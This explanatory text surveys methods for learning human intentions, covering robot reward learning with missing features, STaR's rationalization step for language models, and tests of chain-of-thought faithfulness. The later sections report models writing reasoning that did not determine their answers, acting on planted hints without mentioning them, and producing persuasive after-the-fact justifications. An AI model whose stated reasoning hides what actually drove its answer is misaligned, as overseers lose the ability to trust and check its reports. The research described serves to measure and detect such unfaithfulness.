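A low β can serve as a warning only if no available goal happens to fit. In another trial, 12 people guided the arm while keeping the cup away from their own bodies, and the robot again had no feature for this. Some of their paths also stayed well away from the laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to avoid the laptop. Nothing in that demonstration could have shown that the robot had substituted this reason for the real one.

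Other participants took a short path past the laptop while protecting themselves just as well. The robot had low confidence in every goal for those paths, and its confidence in the laptop goal fell when all 12 demonstrations were combined. The disagreement between participants was useful because the two reasons lead to different paths when the laptop is on the short route. A single teacher who always happened to avoid the laptop would have given the robot no such cases.

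Bobu and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limit of the method. They expect it to get worse as robots acquire longer lists of features, because a longer list makes any single action easier to fit. They suggest using much more human input, varied enough that eventually no single wrong goal can explain all of it. ODYSSEUS had the same problem with questions that its theory could explain in the wrong way.

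The robot also made the opposite mistake when the researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, which it did have a feature for. The feature added up the cup's height at every point on the path, so the ideal path lowered the cup to the table at once and slid it along. Most people lowered it gradually, because that is smoother and more natural. A single demonstration could therefore leave the robot unsure of the goal, although all 12 together pointed to the right one. A low β can mean that a feature is missing, or that the designer defined a feature in a way that ordinary people would not follow.

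### Asking for the missing feature

If the robot can tell that its features do not explain a push, it can ask for a new feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) set a threshold for β. Below it, the robot stops trying to interpret the push and asks the person for "feature traces".

To give a trace, the person starts the arm where the missing feature is strongest and moves it to where the feature is absent. If the missing feature is closeness to the laptop, the person starts with the cup directly above the laptop and moves the arm away until the distance feels comfortable. The person does this several times, in different directions and from different heights.

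The feature should fall steadily along a trace, so any earlier point should score higher than any later one, and a trace of 39 points gives 741 ordered pairs. From these pairs, a small neural network learns a score between 0 and 1 that follows this order. The robot adds the score to its list of features with a weight of zero, then uses the push that it could not explain to set the new weight.

This repair resembles those of ODYSSEUS, except that the person supplies the missing piece, as Protos's teacher did. A trace also avoids the limits of Protos's fixed language, because the person shows the concern by moving the arm, without having to name it.

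The trace can also misrepresent what the person meant, because the network may learn from any feature that changes along with the intended one. When the researchers gave the network both the positions of the robot's parts and the orientation of its hand, accidental correlations made training surprisingly difficult. They reported results for networks given only positions or only orientations, so somebody had already decided which kind of information mattered. The Calendar Apprentice had the same problem with features that merely accompanied a professor's reasons.

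Within those limits the method worked well. In three tasks where one feature was missing, it learned more accurate goals from traces than another program learned directly from full demonstrations. This was true regardless of the amount of data, even though the demonstrations contained more points on average. In a second study, 12 people unfamiliar with the method taught features in a simulator. Their features were much closer to an expert's than to random ones.

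But the researchers had told these people which feature to teach. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet tested whether people can teach a feature they know only implicitly, as someone would when correcting a robot on impulse. They think it fair to assume that people know what they were trying to correct. That is probably true of a cup near a laptop, but less likely for something like comfort, which they mention as a concern that a person might recognize without knowing how to teach. The research on experts' verbal reports also gives some reason to doubt this assumption.

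*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to full demonstrations. The person teaches each feature separately, then shows the robot how to combine them. This requires more from the person, who has to know at the start which features matter, because there is no failed explanation to show that one is missing.

### Telling neglect from indifference

An unexplained push is at least something the robot can detect. When people demonstrate a task, they may not show something they care about because they were attending to something else. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who concentrates on keeping a cup upright while carrying it across a table. The cup passes a laptop at a different distance in each demonstration. The person may not care about the distance, or may care but not have been thinking about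 it.

Their mathematical model shows why watching cannot settle the matter. The probability of a path depends on a sum over the features:

P(path) ∝ e^(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

For each feature, φ is its total along the path, θ is how much the person cares about it, and β is how much attention the person gave it. β and θ appear only as a product, so if the person paid no attention to the laptop, every value of θ for the laptop makes the demonstrations equally likely. More demonstrations from a person who still ignores the laptop would not show how much they care about it. The same argument applies to any apprentice that only watches, though the earlier papers did not state it so exactly.

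The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, because people tend to keep steady what they attend to. It compares this variation with the variation in simulated demonstrations, where the researchers know which features mattered. It then names the neglected feature, for example by saying "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations.

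Merker and colleagues tested this with 12 people and a real robot arm. After the robot named the feature, the new demonstrations improved its learned goal by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range between the worst and best paths. The learned goal got worse by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance, and by 0.016 when it first showed people what it had learned so far. The gain is small but statistically clear, and it suggests that a robot does better when it names its uncertainty than when people have to infer it from its behavior.

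The study did not test whether the question can distinguish people who neglect a feature from people who do not care about it. The researchers told all the participants beforehand to care about all four features, and the robot always named the right one. Someone who did not mind how close the cup came to the laptop might start keeping them apart simply because the robot had mentioned the distance. DISCIPLE ran a similar risk when it proposed reasons for its expert to accept. Merker and colleagues ask for an action instead of a yes, which gives more information, but the person still acts after hearing the suggestion.

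*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) replaces the new demonstrations with choices between two paths. The robot again names the features it is unsure about and asks the person to judge the paths on those alone. It then assumes the person did so, and if they preferred a path for some other reason, it attributes the preference to one of the named features. Both methods choose from a list of candidate features, so unlike a feature trace, they cannot discover a concern that is missing from the list.

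### Reasons written to fit a known answer

Language models often answer difficult questions better if they first write out their reasoning. Training them to do this takes examples of good reasoning, which take a lot of work to write, while questions with bare answers are plentiful. In *STaR* (short for "Self-Taught Reasoner"), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed how to start this training with about ten worked examples and a large set of questions with answers.

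The model writes reasoning and an answer for each question, and the researchers keep the reasoning only if the answer is right. They train the model on the reasoning they kept, have the improved model try all the questions again, and repeat. Like LEAP, the model learns nothing from the questions it fails, and Zelikman and colleagues found that the process eventually stalls as a result.

Their solution was a step they call rationalization. They take each question the model got wrong, mark the correct answer in the prompt, and ask for reasoning that leads to it. If the model then gives the correct answer, they remove the mark and add the new reasoning to the training data as if the model had thought of it without help. Ordinary reasoning comes from p(r | x), the model's distribution over reasons r given a question x, while rationalization uses p(r | x, y), which also includes the answer y.

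They tested this on multiple-choice questions about everyday life, mostly with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

| Model and training | Correct answers | Share of training questions used |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, trained on answers alone | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-J, STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-J, STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 86.7% |
| GPT-3, about 30 times larger, trained on answers alone | 73.0% | 100% |

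Rationalization also sped up learning to add. After one round of training, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32%. It made little difference on school mathematics problems, where the score was 10.7% with it and 10.1% without it. The run with rationalization had also trained for ten more rounds.

Like ODYSSEUS, rationalization works backward from a step that the program assumes is right, but it has no library of cases to test the result. STaR checks only whether the reasoning ends in the right answer, which is hardly a check when the prompt marks that answer. Zelikman and colleagues saw the consequence when they included some marked answers in the training data to keep the model from losing the ability to rationalize. The model seemed to learn that the marked answer is always correct.

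One of these questions was where Billy might have been while he waited with his coffee for his wife to arrive from France. The options included an airport and a train station, and the data set's answer was the train station. The model had to justify this human choice but could not explain it. It argued for the airport, writing that people wait for flights there, and then concluded that the answer was therefore the train station. Whoever chose that answer may have been thinking of a train through the Channel Tunnel, but the data set does not record a reason.

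Bad reasoning also passed the check when no answer was marked. Asked where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel has run home, the model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and correctly chose the tree. A model guessing among five options will be right about a fifth of the time. The check is much more reliable for arithmetic, because a mistake in the working nearly always produces a wrong total. It therefore works best where a proof would be possible anyway, and worst for the kind of judgment that learning apprentices needed a fallback for.

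Zelikman and colleagues also asked 20 people to rank different explanations of the same correct answers. The participants were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's reasons to reasons that other people had written. The researchers did not take this as proof of human-level explanation, since many of the human reasons were poor. In one version of the source data, a single sentence about rivers and valleys appears more than 400 times. The ranking shows that the model learned to write reasons that people find convincing, whether or not they resemble what led someone to the answer.

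Zelikman and colleagues wanted more correct answers and got them, so by their own standard this is not a failure. Later researchers have built on the same loop. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a paper on teaching models broader strategies for reasoning, describes the core of STaR as producing synthetic reasons by sampling and verification. It also notes that the method needs no true reasons to learn from.

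### Testing whether the stated reasoning mattered

A second question concerns the model's reasons rather than those of the person who supplied the training answers. When a model writes reasoning before its answer, that reasoning may not be what determined the answer. Researchers can test this more directly than they could with a human expert, because they can alter the written reasoning, run the same model again and see whether the answer changes.

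*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarizes two kinds of result. Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that a model's answer often stays the same when researchers cut its reasoning short or insert errors into it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) put a hint favoring one answer in the prompt, and the models acted on the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. Similarly, the stocking shoppers did not mention the effect of position.

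*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a finer version of the first test on 16 models. The test removes one step at a time from the written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes, which measures how necessary the step is. It also gives the model only that step and checks whether the model can recover the answer, which measures whether the step is sufficient. If a model really works through its reasoning, the steps should be necessary but not sufficient.

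The general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, needed fewer than 18% of their steps. OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained to reason with reinforcement learning, needed 74% to 88% of its steps on five of six tasks, and almost no single step was enough by itself. On the sixth task, a set of medical questions, it needed only 24%. A "reasoning" mode does not always make a model's steps more necessary. When Grok-4 judged whether a text was positive or negative, its steps were less necessary in that mode than without it.

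A low figure does not prove that the written reasons are false, because the question may be so easy that the model can answer it without any given step. Even if the figure is high and the model needed every step it wrote, it may not have mentioned a hint that also swayed its answer.

A prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns a model against two different faults, writing reasoning that does not represent how it reached its answer and leaving out something that helped cause the answer. Removing steps can expose reasoning that had no effect. Planting a hint can show that the model left out a cause, but only the cause the researcher planted.

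Some researchers instead look for the reason inside the model, which ODYSSEUS could not do with the physician. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, trace how ideas appear and move through the model's layers as it writes each word of its reasoning, and describe the result in words. They train a classifier on these traces to recognize unfaithful reasoning, and report that the approach also works on other data sets and model designs.

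Describing a model's internal state in words can bring the original problem back. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes this argument about systems that describe the state in text and are scored on how well the state can be rebuilt from the description. A description can score well without being accurate, just as reasoning can lead to the right answer without being how the model reached it. The classifier of Wang and colleagues has a different objective, but it has to learn from examples of faithful and unfaithful reasoning, so it can be no more reliable than the method used to label them.
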